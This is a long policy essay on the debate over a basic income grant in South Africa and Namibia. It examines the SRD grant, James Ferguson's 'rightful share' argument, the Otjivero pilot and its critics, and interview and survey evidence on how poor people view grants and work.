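The social development department has been preparing a replacement called Basic Income Support. It took a draft to Cabinet in November 2024, and Cabinet sent it back, asking for stronger links between the payment and employment. According to GroundUp's *Cabinet sent basic income grant plan back to the drawing board*, Brenda Sibeko, the official in charge, said colleagues had conceded that the country had not created enough jobs for people to do without the grant. The department revised the plan with other departments, and in mid-2026 it was answering a three-page list of questions from the Treasury.

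In November 2026 Ganief Hendricks, the deputy minister, told Parliament that the policy was ready but the Treasury had "insisted" on waiting for the appeal court's ruling (Damons 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The department still hopes for final Cabinet approval by the end of March 2027. That looks optimistic, because the plan has yet to go out for public comment and Parliament would then have to amend the Social Assistance Act. The extension of the SRD grant to March 2028 is meant to cover the gap.

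The Treasury says it is worried about whether the country can afford the policy in the long run. It already spends about R36 billion a year on the SRD grant, and a permanent grant of the same size for the same people would cost no more. But the state would lose its freedom to freeze the grant, narrow it or let it end. The Treasury has reason to value that freedom, since a permanent grant would probably rise with inflation as the others do, and courts would be stricter about any cut. The campaigners' full demand would cost much more. Paying R855 a month to all 17.4 million working-age people below the food poverty line would cost about R179 billion a year, five times the present SRD budget. The Universal Basic Income Coalition's *UBIC Position Paper* (2024) asks for a payment to everyone aged 18 to 59, which would cost still more before any of it was recovered through tax.

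The other dispute is about whether recipients should have to look for work. President Cyril Ramaphosa announced in February 2026 that the SRD grant would become a permanent "livelihoods" grant. Finance minister Enoch Godongwana did not mention this in his October mini-budget. He said the government would combine the grant with "labour market activation, skills development and enterprise support", using a new data platform to connect recipients with jobs and training and to catch false claims. Campaigners expect the Treasury to turn these links into conditions, so that people who don't look for work would lose the grant.

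The Universal Basic Income Coalition objects that people are unemployed because there are too few jobs, so punishing them for not searching hard enough treats a shortage as a personal failing. The labour figures mostly support this, because most unemployed people are already searching. A search condition would fall mainly on discouraged job-seekers, many of whom have stopped because there is nothing nearby to apply for. Taxi fares to look for work in town could use up much of the R370 grant. The coalition also says the evidence clearly shows that conditions exclude people without helping them into work, but it cites a fact sheet by one of its own members, the Institute for Economic Justice. Its objection is weaker against optional help, such as a training place that people can decline and still keep the grant.

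Requiring recipients to look for work might still have political uses. In rich countries with low unemployment, this condition helps officials separate people who want work from people who do not. South Africa has too few vacancies for that, so the condition would mostly let recipients show willingness to work, much as token work did for the imaginary claimants in the Cape Town survey. Taxpayers might accept the grant more readily as a result. But recipients who miss an appointment or cannot get online could lose the grant, and SASSA already refuses many people for similar reasons.

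### What the emergency made possible

By March 2028 the grant will have run for nearly eight years, with one gap of three months. Fouksman and Dawson argue that calling it an emergency measure first made it possible to pay unemployed adults and then blocked anything more lasting. Campaigners who wanted a basic income have spent much of their energy keeping the grant from expiring or fighting changes to its rules. Even their case for the grant has relied on hunger, which supports relief for as long as people are hungry, rather than on a lasting claim to a share of the country's income.

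The first half of this argument is well supported. Advocates had argued for a basic income on grounds of poverty since before 2002 without success, but a lockdown led the government to agree to a grant in under four weeks. The amount was also close to what the committee had proposed, since R100 in 2000 prices was worth roughly R300 by 2020, though the SRD grant went only to people with almost nothing. Skweyiya's objection that the public service could not cope also proved wrong. SASSA paid millions of new people within months by applying online checks to everyone, but those checks now exclude people who have no phone or whose records are out of date.

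It is harder to show that the emergency label prevented a permanent grant. The government had refused one before the emergency, and objections to the cost and to handouts remained when Cabinet sent the draft back in 2024. Without the pandemic, there would most likely have been no payment at all. The label did let the government avoid deciding whether a fit adult without work is entitled to an income in ordinary times. Ministers have renewed the grant each time as a response to an immediate problem, first the virus, then the unrest of July 2021, and later unemployment, although it had by then lasted nearly half a century.

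Recipients cannot count on having the grant the year after next, because no money is set aside beyond its next end date and ministers can change its rules by regulation, without an Act of Parliament. It has risen once since 2020, while the older grants have gone up every year. The coalition quotes recipients who use the money for electricity, food and transport to job interviews.

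## Can income be claimed as a share of a country's wealth?

In *Give a Man a Fish* (2015), the anthropologist James Ferguson argues that people can claim a cash grant the way an owner claims rent, as their "rightful share" of what their country produces. Unlike a claim based on hunger, an owner's claim doesn't end when the person is fed. A woman who inherits a tenth of a farm gets a tenth of its rent whether she is rich or poor, busy or idle, and she owes nobody thanks for it.

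### From a common inheritance to a monthly payment

Ferguson (2024) restates the argument in *Redistribution of What?*. He points out that people today work no harder than their great-grandparents but produce far more, because earlier generations left them machines, knowledge and institutions. Ferguson takes this idea from the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin, who wrote in the 1890s that everyone has an equal right to the wealth accumulated in the past.

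Ferguson next argues that many of the people who built this wealth never owned any of it. South Africa's mines relied on migrant workers, and the unpaid work of women in the rural reserves supported those workers' families. Ferguson counts suffering and care as contributions too. He concludes that the productive system belongs to the descendants of everyone who built it, not only to current shareholders. Since owners receive part of the proceeds whether or not they work, he argues, every member of society should get a regular payment, with the amount decided through politics.

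Such a payment would differ from a wage because the recipient gives no labour in exchange, and from a gift because the giver may not withhold it and the recipient need not be grateful. Ferguson's model comes from studies of hunting peoples, among whom everyone who is there when the meat arrives gets some. Fouksman (2015) explains in *What Shall the Fishermen Become?*, a review of Ferguson's book, that someone who fails to hand out a share has neglected a duty, and the person who goes without has good reason to be angry.

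It is hard to dispute that today's wealth is mostly inherited, but Ferguson's two main premises support different payments. He describes the productive system as worldwide, so all of humanity would be its heirs, and Namibians would have no special claim to what Namibia produces. A claim based on dispossession belongs to the descendants of the dispossessed, so a white farmer's daughter would get nothing. To justify an equal payment to everyone in one country, Ferguson needs a further premise about who belongs together, and he leaves that question open.

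### What land politics offers

Ferguson draws the moral force of his argument from the struggle over land. South Africans whose families lost land under colonial rule and apartheid want it back because it was theirs, not as a favour. Few people would call a family dependent for accepting the return of a stolen farm.

Ferguson thinks land is a poor guide to what a country should now share out, however. Agriculture produced about 2.5% of South Africa's GDP in 2021, and 68% of the population lived in towns. Confiscating every large farm would leave almost all of the economy untouched, so he objects that such a plan is not nearly radical enough. A government can seize a farm or a mine and divide it up, but most of the economy now consists of services such as banks, shops and phone networks. These are worth little in pieces, so people can share the income they bring in instead.

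In Namibia, Ferguson found that campaigners for a basic income still spoke of what people had lost under colonial rule, but asked for monthly cash instead of land. They said that citizens were the real owners of the country and its minerals. Minerals are the easiest case because nobody made them, and Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. It is harder to persuade people that they own part of a supermarket chain's profits.

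### Why wages no longer do the job

The South African writer Hein Marais reaches a similar conclusion in *In the Balance* (2022). He attacks what he calls the "double fiction" that anyone who wants paid work can find it and that paid work brings security. Governments rely on growth to create jobs and on jobs to provide incomes. In South Africa, growth has not created enough jobs, and close to a third of employed people earn too little for basic food and other necessities. In a 2021 poll, 46% of South Africans said that someone in their household had gone without a cash income at least several times in the past year.

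His global evidence is less clear. The share of the world's adults in work fell from 63% in 1991 to about 57% in 2019, but this was partly because people stayed in school longer and populations aged. In many poor countries, as Marais notes, most people have always lived from family farms and small trading, so most income there has never come from wages. The argument suits South Africa best, because so many households there had lost their land and come to depend on wages before jobs became scarce.

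Marais still wants governments to pursue more and better jobs, but he argues that they should stop making a decent life depend on having one. He wants a universal basic income to be part of a larger change in economic policy. The failure of the wage system shows that people need another source of income, but not that they own a share of the country's wealth, which is the claim Ferguson defends.

### Did grants creep towards everyone?

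Ferguson saw southern Africa's grants as a step towards a universal income. Most of them depended on age or disability rather than past employment or contributions, which broke the link between benefits and jobs in European welfare states. The main group left out was able-bodied adults, on the assumption that they could find work. Mass unemployment made that assumption harder to defend every year. Ferguson also thought that people who start receiving something from the state come to expect more from it.

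Paying everyone also avoids a practical problem. In Antipode's *Book Review Symposium* (2017), Ferguson pointed out that a state cannot means-test payments without knowing people's incomes, and that most states in poorer parts of the world do not know them.

Fouksman objected at the time that Ferguson wrote as if means-tested grants were about to turn into a basic income, and that he said little about why the South African government had already rejected one. Ferguson was more cautious in conversation than in his book, telling Loher, Piart and colleagues (2016), in *On the New Politics of Distribution*, that he doubted whether any country would adopt a basic income.

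South Africa has since begun to pay unemployed adults, as his argument implied it would have to. But the change came suddenly, during a lockdown, and the older grants have hardly expanded. In the Antipode symposium, the geographer Sophie Oldfield put the share of South Africans receiving grants at 30%. It is now 40%, but would be about 27% without the SRD grant.

The practical argument for paying everyone has also weakened, because the South African state can now check millions of bank accounts every month. The checks wrongly exclude many people, but they also hold down spending. Ferguson was right that the state would find it hard to keep ignoring jobless adults. So far it has responded with a small, conditional payment that it can withdraw.

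### Should surfers be paid?

The usual objection to income without work is that it is unfair to those who work. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known version, writing that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. Rawls wanted society to arrange its inequalities for the benefit of the worst-off, and he did not want surfers to count as the worst-off simply because they had no income. He therefore treated leisure as a good. On this view, a surfer who takes a working day of extra leisure already has as much as the poorest worker, and so has no claim to public money.

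The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs replied in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991) that jobs are themselves valuable assets when there are too few to go round. Suppose a cleaner earns R6,000 a month, and an equally good cleaner who is out of work would gladly do the job for R4,000. The employed cleaner gets the other R2,000 for holding a scarce job, not for effort or skill, and Van Parijs calls it a rent. He proposes to tax such rents, along with inherited wealth, and divide the proceeds equally. The surfer then takes nothing that the workers have earned, because he has left his share of the jobs to someone else and gets its value in money.

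Critics object that a man who never wanted a job gives up nothing by not having one. Van Parijs can reply that someone who inherits part of a house is owed her share even if she would never live there. This analogy will persuade only people who already accept that jobs are common property, and most workers probably feel that their job is their own.

Much of this dispute does not arise in South Africa. Rawls assumed a society with plenty of work to be done, in which jobs are not scarce or rationed, so his objection hardly applies to the unemployed son in the Eastern Cape. Van Parijs's argument grows stronger as jobs become scarcer, but that does not mean every worker can afford the tax. Many South African workers are poor themselves, so most of the money would have to come from well-paid employees and property owners.

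Ferguson adds that rich people already live on money they did not work for. In his reply to the Antipode reviewers, he cites a calculation by the policy writer Matt Bruenig that 30% of income in the United States goes to owners of capital as interest, rent and dividends. Few people worry that this will ruin the recipients' character. The comparison shows that the work norm applies mainly to people without property. A critic could reply, however, that shareholders have a legal title that citizens lack.

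### Who counts as an owner?

A country that pays people a share of its wealth has to decide who counts as a shareholder. If only citizens qualify, some of the poorest people living there get nothing. Foreigners without papers are often worse off than their neighbours. Ferguson told Loher and colleagues that most of South Africa's poorest people are Mozambicans and Zimbabweans, though that is almost certainly an exaggeration, since millions of citizens live below the food poverty line.

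He suggests sharing based on "presence" instead, as hunters share meat with whoever is in the camp. States already do this in part when they teach or vaccinate children without asking their nationality, because nobody gains from having them ill or on the streets. South African welfare officials told him that they would rather not have to establish who was a citizen.

But a hunting camp is small, and everyone in it can see how many people are eating. If a country paid everyone who was present, it would attract people from poorer countries next door, and voters would probably cut the payment or close the border. Ferguson replies that jobs raise the same problem, since South Africans have attacked foreigners for supposedly taking their jobs. He is right, but this shows only that paying people as owners would not end the dispute over who belongs. He acknowledges in the symposium that sharing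 by presence is more an aspiration than an existing practice.

The economist Maliha Safri, another contributor to the symposium, asks why the rich should get a payment that Ferguson presents as a right of the poor. If everyone is an owner, the rich are owners too, and the state can recover their payment through tax. Safri also worries that governments might hand out cash and then close clinics and schools. Ferguson answers that no campaigner he has met in southern Africa wants that, but he concedes that cash payments do not in themselves prevent it.

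### A village in Namibia

Namibia, which was under South African rule until 1990, came closer than South Africa to trying the idea. In 2002 a government tax commission proposed a grant for everyone, paid for by a tax on the spending of the well-off. Churches, trade unions, charities and AIDS organisations then formed a coalition to campaign for it. According to the South African Labour Bulletin's *Namibia spearhead Basic Income Grant* (2021), the International Monetary Fund did all it could to discourage the government, and ministers could not agree. After two years without a breakthrough, the coalition decided to pay the grant itself in one place and show the results.

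It chose Otjivero, a settlement about 100 kilometres east of the capital, Windhoek, and the tiny nearby town of Omitara. Laid-off farm workers had settled there on state land from 1992, mostly because they had nowhere else to go. The surrounding farm owners accused them of poaching and refused to hire them.

*Making the difference!* (Haarmann, Haarmann and colleagues, 2009) reports that the coalition registered every household on a single day, 31 July 2007, so that nobody could move in to qualify. From January 2008 to December 2009, the coalition paid N$100 a month, with no conditions, to each of the 930 residents under 60. Older people already had a state pension. A caregiver, usually the mother, collected the money for anyone under 21. The payment was about two-thirds of the N$152 a person needed each month for food alone.

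Residents elected an 18-member committee to advise people on spending, and it persuaded the owners of shebeens (informal bars) to close on payday. The researchers surveyed 52 households two months before the first payment and returned in July and November 2008. They also used records from the school, the clinic and the police.

| Measure | Before the grant | First year of the grant |
|---|---|---|
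| People below the food poverty line | 76% | 37% |
| Underweight young children | 42% | 10% |
| School drop-out rate | 30–40% | about 0% |
| Crimes reported, mid-January to end of October | 85 | 54 |
| People over 15 earning an income | 44% | 55% |
| Monthly income per head, without the grant | N$118 | N$152 |

The researchers concluded that the grant had made people more active, not lazy. Average household income from self-employment rose from N$170 a month to N$681 as residents baked bread, made bricks and sewed dresses, often for customers who were spending their own grants. Poor relatives also moved in, and families shared the grant with them although they could not register for it. Newcomers added 27% to the original membership of the surveyed households, and the grant came to N$67 per person in November 2008, down from N$89 in January.

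### How good is the evidence?

The economist Rigmar Osterkamp, who worked in Namibia at the time, criticized the study in Development and Cooperation's *Lessons from failure* (2013). The researchers had not compared Otjivero with a similar village that got no grant, so nobody can tell how much would have changed anyway. They also refused to publish their data, citing residents' privacy, which researchers normally protect by removing names. Osterkamp also found the results implausible. Income excluding the grant had supposedly grown by 29% in a year, three times as fast as China's economy, and children had gained weight very quickly although monthly spending on food rose by only N$15 a person.

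The comparison with China is weak. The donors were adding about three-quarters to the average income in a very poor village, and some of that money was bound to be spent with bakers and brickmakers. Osterkamp's point about food is harder to answer. Haarmann and colleagues had argued that a comparison village would be statistically difficult and ethically problematic, but many studies of cash grants have used one. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), which promotes basic income worldwide, accepted this criticism. The project's leaders replied to Osterkamp that three professors of economics had advised them, and that his own institute had withdrawn an earlier critique of his because of an error. Neither reply makes up for the missing comparison village or the unpublished data.

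Other things changed in Otjivero in 2008. A doctor began bringing HIV medicine to the settlement every month, so patients no longer had to pay for taxis to a distant town. A new police commander arrived in April. The school principal, who supplied the drop-out figures, was deputy director of the committee that helped to run the project. Some of the reported changes rest on very few cases. The 42% fall in the number of children missing school for lack of money, for example, was from 12 children to 7. The summary also gives the drop in crime as 42%, but the drop in the police figures is 36.5%.

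The crime figures are more persuasive broken down by type than as a total. Cases of illegal hunting and trespassing fell from 20 to 1 and stock theft from 16 to 9, while offences such as assault and reckless driving fell only from 28 to 27. We would expect this pattern if people had stopped poaching because they had enough to eat. It seems safe to say that the grant reduced hunger in Otjivero, but the size of its effects is uncertain.

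The pilot provided even less evidence about a national grant. Donors, many of them German churches, supplied the money, so the village gained without anyone in it paying more tax. A national grant would take money from some Namibians to pay others. The coalition put the net cost at N$1.2 billion to N$1.6 billion a year, or 2.2% to 3% of GDP. The pilot also did not test Ferguson's idea, because the villagers received a gift from foreign donors rather than a share of their own country's wealth.

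### What Namibia did instead

The government did not include the grant in its March 2009 budget (van den Bosch, *ECONOMY*, 2009) and never adopted it. Opponents said that poor people would become lazy or waste the money, and ministers worried about the cost. Osterkamp reports that one senior official criticised the campaigners for not starting from the gaps in the existing grants. Better research would have removed one excuse for refusing, but ministers were divided before there was any research. After 2009 the coalition paid residents N$80 a month, then smaller sums at irregular intervals, and made the last payment in September 2012.

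The campaign seemed to have won in 2015. Hage Geingob, the pilot's first donor, became president and appointed the coalition's chairman, Bishop Zephania Kameeta, as minister for poverty eradication. Haarmann, Haarmann and Jauch write in *Basic Income Grant* (2019) that Kameeta promised a national grant within six months. His ministry instead set up a food bank that gave parcels to some poor people in towns. As late as June 2019, Kameeta told an audience in Germany that payments would probably start the following year.

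In 2022 Namibia's government replaced the food bank with a grant of N$600 a month for poor households. According to allAfrica, the grant now reaches 27,132 beneficiaries. That costs about N$195 million a year. Paying the same amount to all 1.82 million adults in the country would cost about N$13 billion, or 67 times as much. In October 2026 the ministry in charge stopped registering new applicants because the money had run out.

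Far more people depend on the older grants. A 2025 survey found that 20.8% of adults, or about 378,000 people, live mainly on state grants, most of them on the old-age pension (breakdown in allAfrica). *The Inevitability of a Universal BIG* (2026), an editorial in The Namibian prompted by the survey, calls a basic income grant for everyone inevitable. Campaigners have had reason to expect one several times since 2002.

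### Does talk of shares move anyone?

Ferguson hopes that people who see themselves as owners will demand more. As evidence he cites South Africa's frequent protests over water and sanitation, which he attributes to people's high expectations of the state. He also notes that grant recipients complain about queues and small amounts instead of giving thanks. But someone who believes that the law entitles her to help because she is poor would complain in the same way, so this behaviour does not show that recipients think of themselves as owners. Ferguson accepts that the idea of a share is only one of several that people hold about grants. Some people think of the state as a parent, or of sharing as a Christian duty.

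The Namibian campaign combined several of these ideas. In his foreword to the 2009 report, Kameeta compared the grant to the loaves and fishes and to manna from heaven, which are gifts in the Bible. The campaigners were mostly church leaders, trade unionists and researchers who lobbied ministers, and they never built a mass movement that could make refusal politically damaging. Years after the payments ended, some Otjivero residents stood up to armed police, but they were demanding jobs at a new school hostel.

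The coalition still bases its argument on ownership. In its October 2026 statement it refuses to accept that a country "endowed with enormous natural resources" has no money for its poorest citizens. Its long-term goal is a universal grant, but for now it is asking the ministry to reopen registration and accept sworn statements from people in informal settlements who have no municipal bill to prove where they live.

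## Do unemployed people accept income without work?

The Otjivero residents who stood up to armed police were asking for jobs, and other unemployed people in southern Africa mostly ask for them too. For *The moral economy of work*, Fouksman (2020) held 44 interviews in 2016 and 2017 in Jeppestown, a poor part of inner Johannesburg. She asked whether the state should extend its grants to more of the unemployed. About half said this was a bad idea, and some changed their minds in one direction or the other as they talked. But nearly everyone, including those who liked the idea, said they would choose a jobs programme if they could have only one policy.

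### Money from work, and decent money for work

Most of the people Fouksman interviewed were in their twenties or thirties and had come to the city from KwaZulu-Natal province. Many rented plywood rooms in abandoned factories. Many also had children who received child support grants or lived with a grandparent on a pension, so grants were already helping to provide for their families.

One of them, Phumzile, was 40 and had lost a job dispatching taxis and then a small shop. She lived on her daughter's grant, selling sweets in the street and a little help from a boyfriend. She thought cash for the unemployed could be a good idea, but she would still rather sweep roads for the state. "It's better to work than to get something for nothing," she said. Others thought unearned money did harm. Phakamani, who was 29 and unemployed, said people with a grant would always be in bed. Fouksman's translator,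 Sindi, had noticed that neighbours who won at dice spent the winnings on drink, and suspected people might treat a grant the same way.

Fouksman argues that the rule goes both ways. Money should come from work, but work should also bring in decent money, eventually enough to get out of poverty. People who worked hard for very little also broke the rule, and in Jeppestown this meant migrants. Lundi, who was 25 and had not had a job for five years, said that foreigners would work for R30 a day and that she would not work for less than R30 an hour. Residents also cited foreigners' willingness to work for low pay when they explained why mobs had attacked foreigners there in 2015.

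Fouksman calls these shared beliefs a "moral economy", a phrase from the historian E. P. Thompson. He argued that English crowds in the eighteenth century rioted over bread because they believed in a fair price, and not only because they were hungry. In Jeppestown the belief concerned wages, and Fouksman uses it to explain why South Africans demonstrated for houses, water, land and higher pay, but not for bigger grants or heavier taxes on the rich. Thandaza, a security guard in an expensive supermarket, worked unpaid overtime on a short contract. She told Fouksman that she felt only "a little anger", because the customers might have worked their way up from poverty and one day she might do the same. The court case that #PayTheGrants helped to bring suggests that this has changed a little since unemployed adults have had a grant to defend.

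Fouksman's interviewees had left home to look for work, so they probably believed in jobs more firmly than people who had stayed behind. They also spoke to a visiting academic, with a neighbour translating, and few people would ask for income without work in that setting.

### Grants for children and pensioners

The same people defended the grants that South Africa already paid. When Fouksman asked them about the common accusations that mothers spend child support on make-up and have babies to get it, they rejected both. They viewed grants for themselves differently. Noli, who was 23 and lived on odd jobs, approved of child support and pensions but said that "us young people we need work, not grants". Nontobeko, who was 36 and lived mostly on child support for her three children, thought only children should get a grant.

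Young unemployed people who rejected grants were partly applying the old rule that grants are for people who cannot work, which excludes an unemployed 23-year-old. Fouksman adds that the rule also shaped how they saw themselves. Without a wage, young people struggle to count as adults, and by turning down a grant, at least in conversation, they could show that they were neither children nor pensioners. Mikhail, who was 29, wanted a business loan because it was better to "stand on your own".

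But he wanted that loan from the government, and Phumzile wanted the government to hire her. They did not mind depending on the state as long as they depended on it for work. They also did not want just any work. None of Fouksman's interviewees had joined the Community Work Programme, partly because it paid only R81 a day at the time and partly because they did not know how to get in. Mthokozisi, who was 19, loaded trucks on a five-month contract through a labour broker who kept half his pay. He said that the state should run more programmes like the Community Work Programme but must pay "proper salaries".

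### Who gets called lazy

Hannah Dawson spent twelve months, mostly in 2015 and 2016, in Zandspruit, a settlement of more than 30,000 people on Johannesburg's northern edge. She ran twelve group discussions and interviewed 37 young people repeatedly. In *Labour, laziness and distribution*, Dawson and Fouksman (2020) use this material to ask why unemployed young men, whom others often call lazy, used the word so much themselves.

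The men most readily called people on grants lazy. In one discussion, all but one opposed a government proposal at the time to raise the age limit for child support from 18 to 23. Arnold, a 31-year-old who ran a small gardening business, said that people misuse money they have not worked for. He and another man admitted that a few hundred rand would not even cover food and electricity, yet they still expected it to stop young people from looking for work. None of the men called himself or anyone else in the room lazy. The one dissenter called the accusation an insult and said that black South Africans "deserve to live better because South Africa is rich".

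The men heard the same accusation when they turned down badly paid work. Employers who picked up labourers at the roadside offered R50 to R250 a day for building, gardening or clearing rubble, and migrants usually took the jobs. Zimbabweans waiting there said the locals were choosy, and some South Africans agreed. The men answered that they were refusing exploitation. Tsoanelo, 28, said migrants were taking the country back to apartheid, when a black man could work hard and still be unable to support his family. Lwazi, 31, said he would rather have nothing than earn a small wage and have to give much of it to relatives.

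The third group the young men criticized was officials and politicians. Joel, who had been looking for steady work for five years, said that nobody complained if a government employee failed to turn up. Tebogo was angry about members of parliament who "sit there all day making lots of money". But most of the young men wanted these jobs themselves, and objected mainly to people getting them through party connections. They admired business owners who drove expensive cars, because they assumed these owners had worked for their money.

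All three accusations follow from the two-way rule, although the men knew that it did not describe their labour market. Joel complained that people needed contacts and bribes to find a job. Arnold said on another occasion that state-funded internships ended without a permanent post. Dawson and Fouksman therefore reject the idea that poor people have simply absorbed what politicians say about them. By talking about laziness, the men could keep hoping that effort would be rewarded and also attack people who had grown rich without it.

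This evidence limits what Ferguson can claim for his idea of a rightful share. The men did think they had a claim on what Tsoanelo called "national riches", but they wanted to receive their share as jobs and services. Dawson and Fouksman also cite research in which mothers in Soweto spoke of child support as a gift, not a right.

None of these men had ever received an unconditional income, and they might have thought differently if they had. The residents of Otjivero had received one for two years, so their views provide a rough check. *Work as we knew it has changed* (Fouksman, Dawson and Monteith, 2021) reports that the long-term unemployed there strongly supported a basic income but still saw wages as a more legitimate source of money. An elderly woman who looked after ten children and grandchildren told Fouksman that the best thing the government could do was to build a factory beside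 the village. She wanted to "get out and be active". The grant had been small and had ended years before, so her answer is weak evidence of how people would feel about a generous and permanent one. It does suggest that people's preference for jobs was not due to inexperience with a basic income.

### What people tell survey interviewers

Interviews in two neighbourhoods cannot show how common these views are. *Attitudes to Work and Social Security in South Africa* (Noble, Ntshongwana and Surender, 2008) compared people who called themselves poor or unemployed with everyone else and found that both groups valued paid work highly. Four in five of the unemployed were looking for a job, and most would move, retrain or accept low pay to get one. Most respondents also wanted the state to pay grants to unemployed people, even if this meant higher taxes.

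Later surveys asked more specific questions. *South Africans support social grants* (Moosa and Patel, 2020) reports on a 2018 survey by Afrobarometer, a research network that polls people across Africa face to face. *The BIG question* (Pienaar, Davids and Roberts, 2021) covers surveys by the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), a South African state research institute. *Shifting the narrative about human rights and the economy* (Dor, Matlala and Runciman, 2022), a brief for a campaign project, uses another question from an HSRC survey.

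| What respondents agreed with or supported | When and who | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who is poor should receive a government grant or pension | 2018, 1,800 adults | 76% | Moosa and Patel |
| People become lazy when they rely on grants or pensions | 2018, same survey | 59% | Moosa and Patel |
| Adults "physically able to work" should have to work for any money from the government | 2018, same survey | 53% | Moosa and Patel |
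| A job at any wage is better than no job | 2018, same survey | 79% | Moosa and Patel |
| The government should provide a decent standard of living for the unemployed | 2017, national survey | 85% | Dor and colleagues |
| A universal basic income | 2016, national survey | 63% | Pienaar and colleagues |
| A monthly basic income grant to help people cope during the coronavirus crisis | April–May 2020, 12,312 people online | 65% | Pienaar and colleagues |
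| The same | July–September 2020, 7,966 people online | 61% | Pienaar and colleagues |

Many people must hold views that seem to conflict. Since 76% wanted grants for anyone poor and 59% thought that grants made people lazy, at least 35% held both views. By the same reasoning, at least 29% wanted grants for anyone poor and also wanted fit adults to work for the money.

The Afrobarometer figures cover all adults. Moosa and Patel break them down by age and by how often people had gone without food, water or other basics, but they do not separate the unemployed. The poorest were less suspicious of grants than average, and 51% of them thought that grants made people lazy. People aged 18 to 25 were the most critical, with 67% saying that grants made people lazy and 57% wanting fit adults to work for state money. The opinions that Fouksman and Dawson heard may therefore reflect the speakers' youth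 more than their poverty.

The 2016 question on a basic income came from a European survey and described a tax-funded payment to everyone, working or not, that would replace many other benefits. Support in South Africa was 63%, almost twice Norway's 32%, and of the 23 other countries only Lithuania was higher, at 68%. Comparing the 63% with the 2020 figures is risky, because the later surveys ran online and asked about help in a crisis, but these figures don't show that the pandemic made a basic income more popular. In mid-2020, 69% also supported the SRD grant for everyone with no other income. Support for a basic income was lowest, at 50%, among people who earned more than R20,000 a month.

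### Experiments on deservingness

Surveys of this kind leave respondents to imagine the poor person for themselves. *Racial and class discrimination in assessments of "just desert"* (Seekings, 2007) uses a 2005 survey of 1,200 adults in Cape Town in which interviewers described a specific person in a sentence or two, for example a 55-year-old man called Eddie who was sick, unmarried and childless. They then asked, "Should the Government provide a monthly grant or financial assistance to Eddie?" The person's situation, age, sex, race and family varied from one interview to the next.

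| The imaginary person's situation | Respondents who approved a grant | Average amount they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sick or disabled | 81% | R948 a month |
| Caring for children or elderly parents | 69% | R776 |
| Cannot find work | 55% | R830 |
| Lost a job through drinking or theft, or does not want work | 28% | R717 |

Respondents were much stricter about who should get a grant than about how much it should pay. The old-age pension was then R770 a month, and people who approved a grant for someone who could not find work proposed slightly more. The state now pays unemployed adults R370, about 15% of today's pension. The imaginary person's race made little difference, although white respondents approved fewer grants than African respondents.

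African respondents also distinguished less between people who could not find work and people who seemed to be at fault. With other details held constant, they were 14 percentage points more likely to approve a grant for someone who could not find work than for someone who seemed to be at fault, compared with 33 points among coloured respondents and 49 among white respondents. Seekings suggests that Africans, who lived where unemployment was highest, may have doubted how hard all the jobless were trying. They may equally have thought that trying made little difference to finding work.

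More recent evidence favours the second reading. In 2022, Arthur (2023), in *Cross-national differences in preferences for redistribution among Africa's urban poor*, surveyed 190 people in Khayelitsha and 200 in a poor part of Lusaka, Zambia. She showed each of them six imaginary unemployed people, varied the details at random and asked what, if anything, the government should do for each one. Respondents in Lusaka were 32 percentage points more likely to support someone who was volunteering while looking for a permanent job. In Khayelitsha, looking for a job made no measurable difference, and respondents cared more about whether the person was older, had dependants or lived in a rich suburb.

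Arthur explains this by people's chances of finding work. South Africans are far more likely than Zambians to search without success, so they have less reason to blame someone who has given up. Her sample is small and comes from one part of one township, and the help on offer included several kinds of payment, not only a plain grant. In the 2009 Cape Town survey, most respondents refused a grant to a person who did not want work. Arthur's finding is compatible with this, because someone who has stopped looking may still want a job. Poor South Africans seem to judge people by whether they would work if they could. Many people in Khayelitsha might therefore think it unfair to make recipients prove they are searching.

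Respondents in the 2009 survey were also less willing to support foreigners, especially Nigerians. HSRC's *South Africans are split on whether immigrants should share in our welfare* shows that the public remains divided on this.

### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording. "Poor" brings pensioners and mothers to mind, while "physically able to work" suggests a young man on a street corner. Interviewers also asked different questions. In most surveys, they asked whether people would accept a grant or a basic income, and a majority said yes. Fouksman asked which single policy people would choose, and nearly all said jobs. The same person can give both answers. Arthur's Khayelitsha sample supported 80% of the hypothetical unemployed people, and 92% of the sample preferred an economy in which nearly everyone had a low-paid job to one with high wages and high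 unemployment.

Agree-or-disagree questions may also make people seem more confused than they are, since some respondents agree with almost anything. Arthur classed 90% of her South African respondents as ambivalent about grants. She treated people as consistent only if they approved of grants and rejected three criticisms of them, or disapproved and accepted all three, so anyone who agreed with all four statements counted as ambivalent.

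Wording had its largest effect near the end of Fouksman's fieldwork, when she began to close her interviews by describing the same monthly payment as every citizen's share of South Africa's mineral wealth. People who had firmly opposed a wider grant changed their minds. Mthokozisi, who had said that people on a grant would just sit around and waste it, now said that it was their own money and they could do what they liked with it. He explained that a grant came from the government, while this money would come from the mine.

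This is the best evidence so far that Ferguson's language of ownership can persuade people, but it is weak. Fouksman gave people the new description after a long conversation in which they could probably tell what interested her, and she had no comparison group who heard the old description twice. She also changed two things at once, the source of the money and who was entitled to it, since every citizen would now be paid. An experiment that gave each description to a random half of a large sample would show whether the effect is real.

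The small size of grants only partly explains why some unemployed people prefer work. Lindokhule, a father in Zandspruit, said, "There is nothing you can do with R300", and wanted the state to hire people for R3,000 to R4,500 a month. But the men also thought that the Community Work Programme paid too little, and they still preferred work programmes to grants. Zanele, a 23-year-old in Jeppestown, would support a grant only if it was small enough to keep people looking for work. The 2005 experiment tests the effect of grant size better because respondents could name any amount. They were still 26 points less willing to pay someone who could not find work than someone who was sick. Some people with nothing also value a small grant. In allAfrica's *Time for SA to Ditch the Myths*, Daddy Mabe, who received the R350 grant, says, "You can take 72 hours just to raise R20 when you have nothing."

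Distrust of the state better explains why people would rather have training or a permanent job than cash. Many of the Zandspruit men did not believe that the government would go on paying, and asked what would happen to them when they turned 23. Senosi, who was 23, said that R300 would be gone tomorrow but that skills would last. Their doubts look reasonable, since the SRD grant has repeatedly come close to expiring. But distrust cannot explain the worry about laziness, or why the same people wanted work from a state they considered corrupt.

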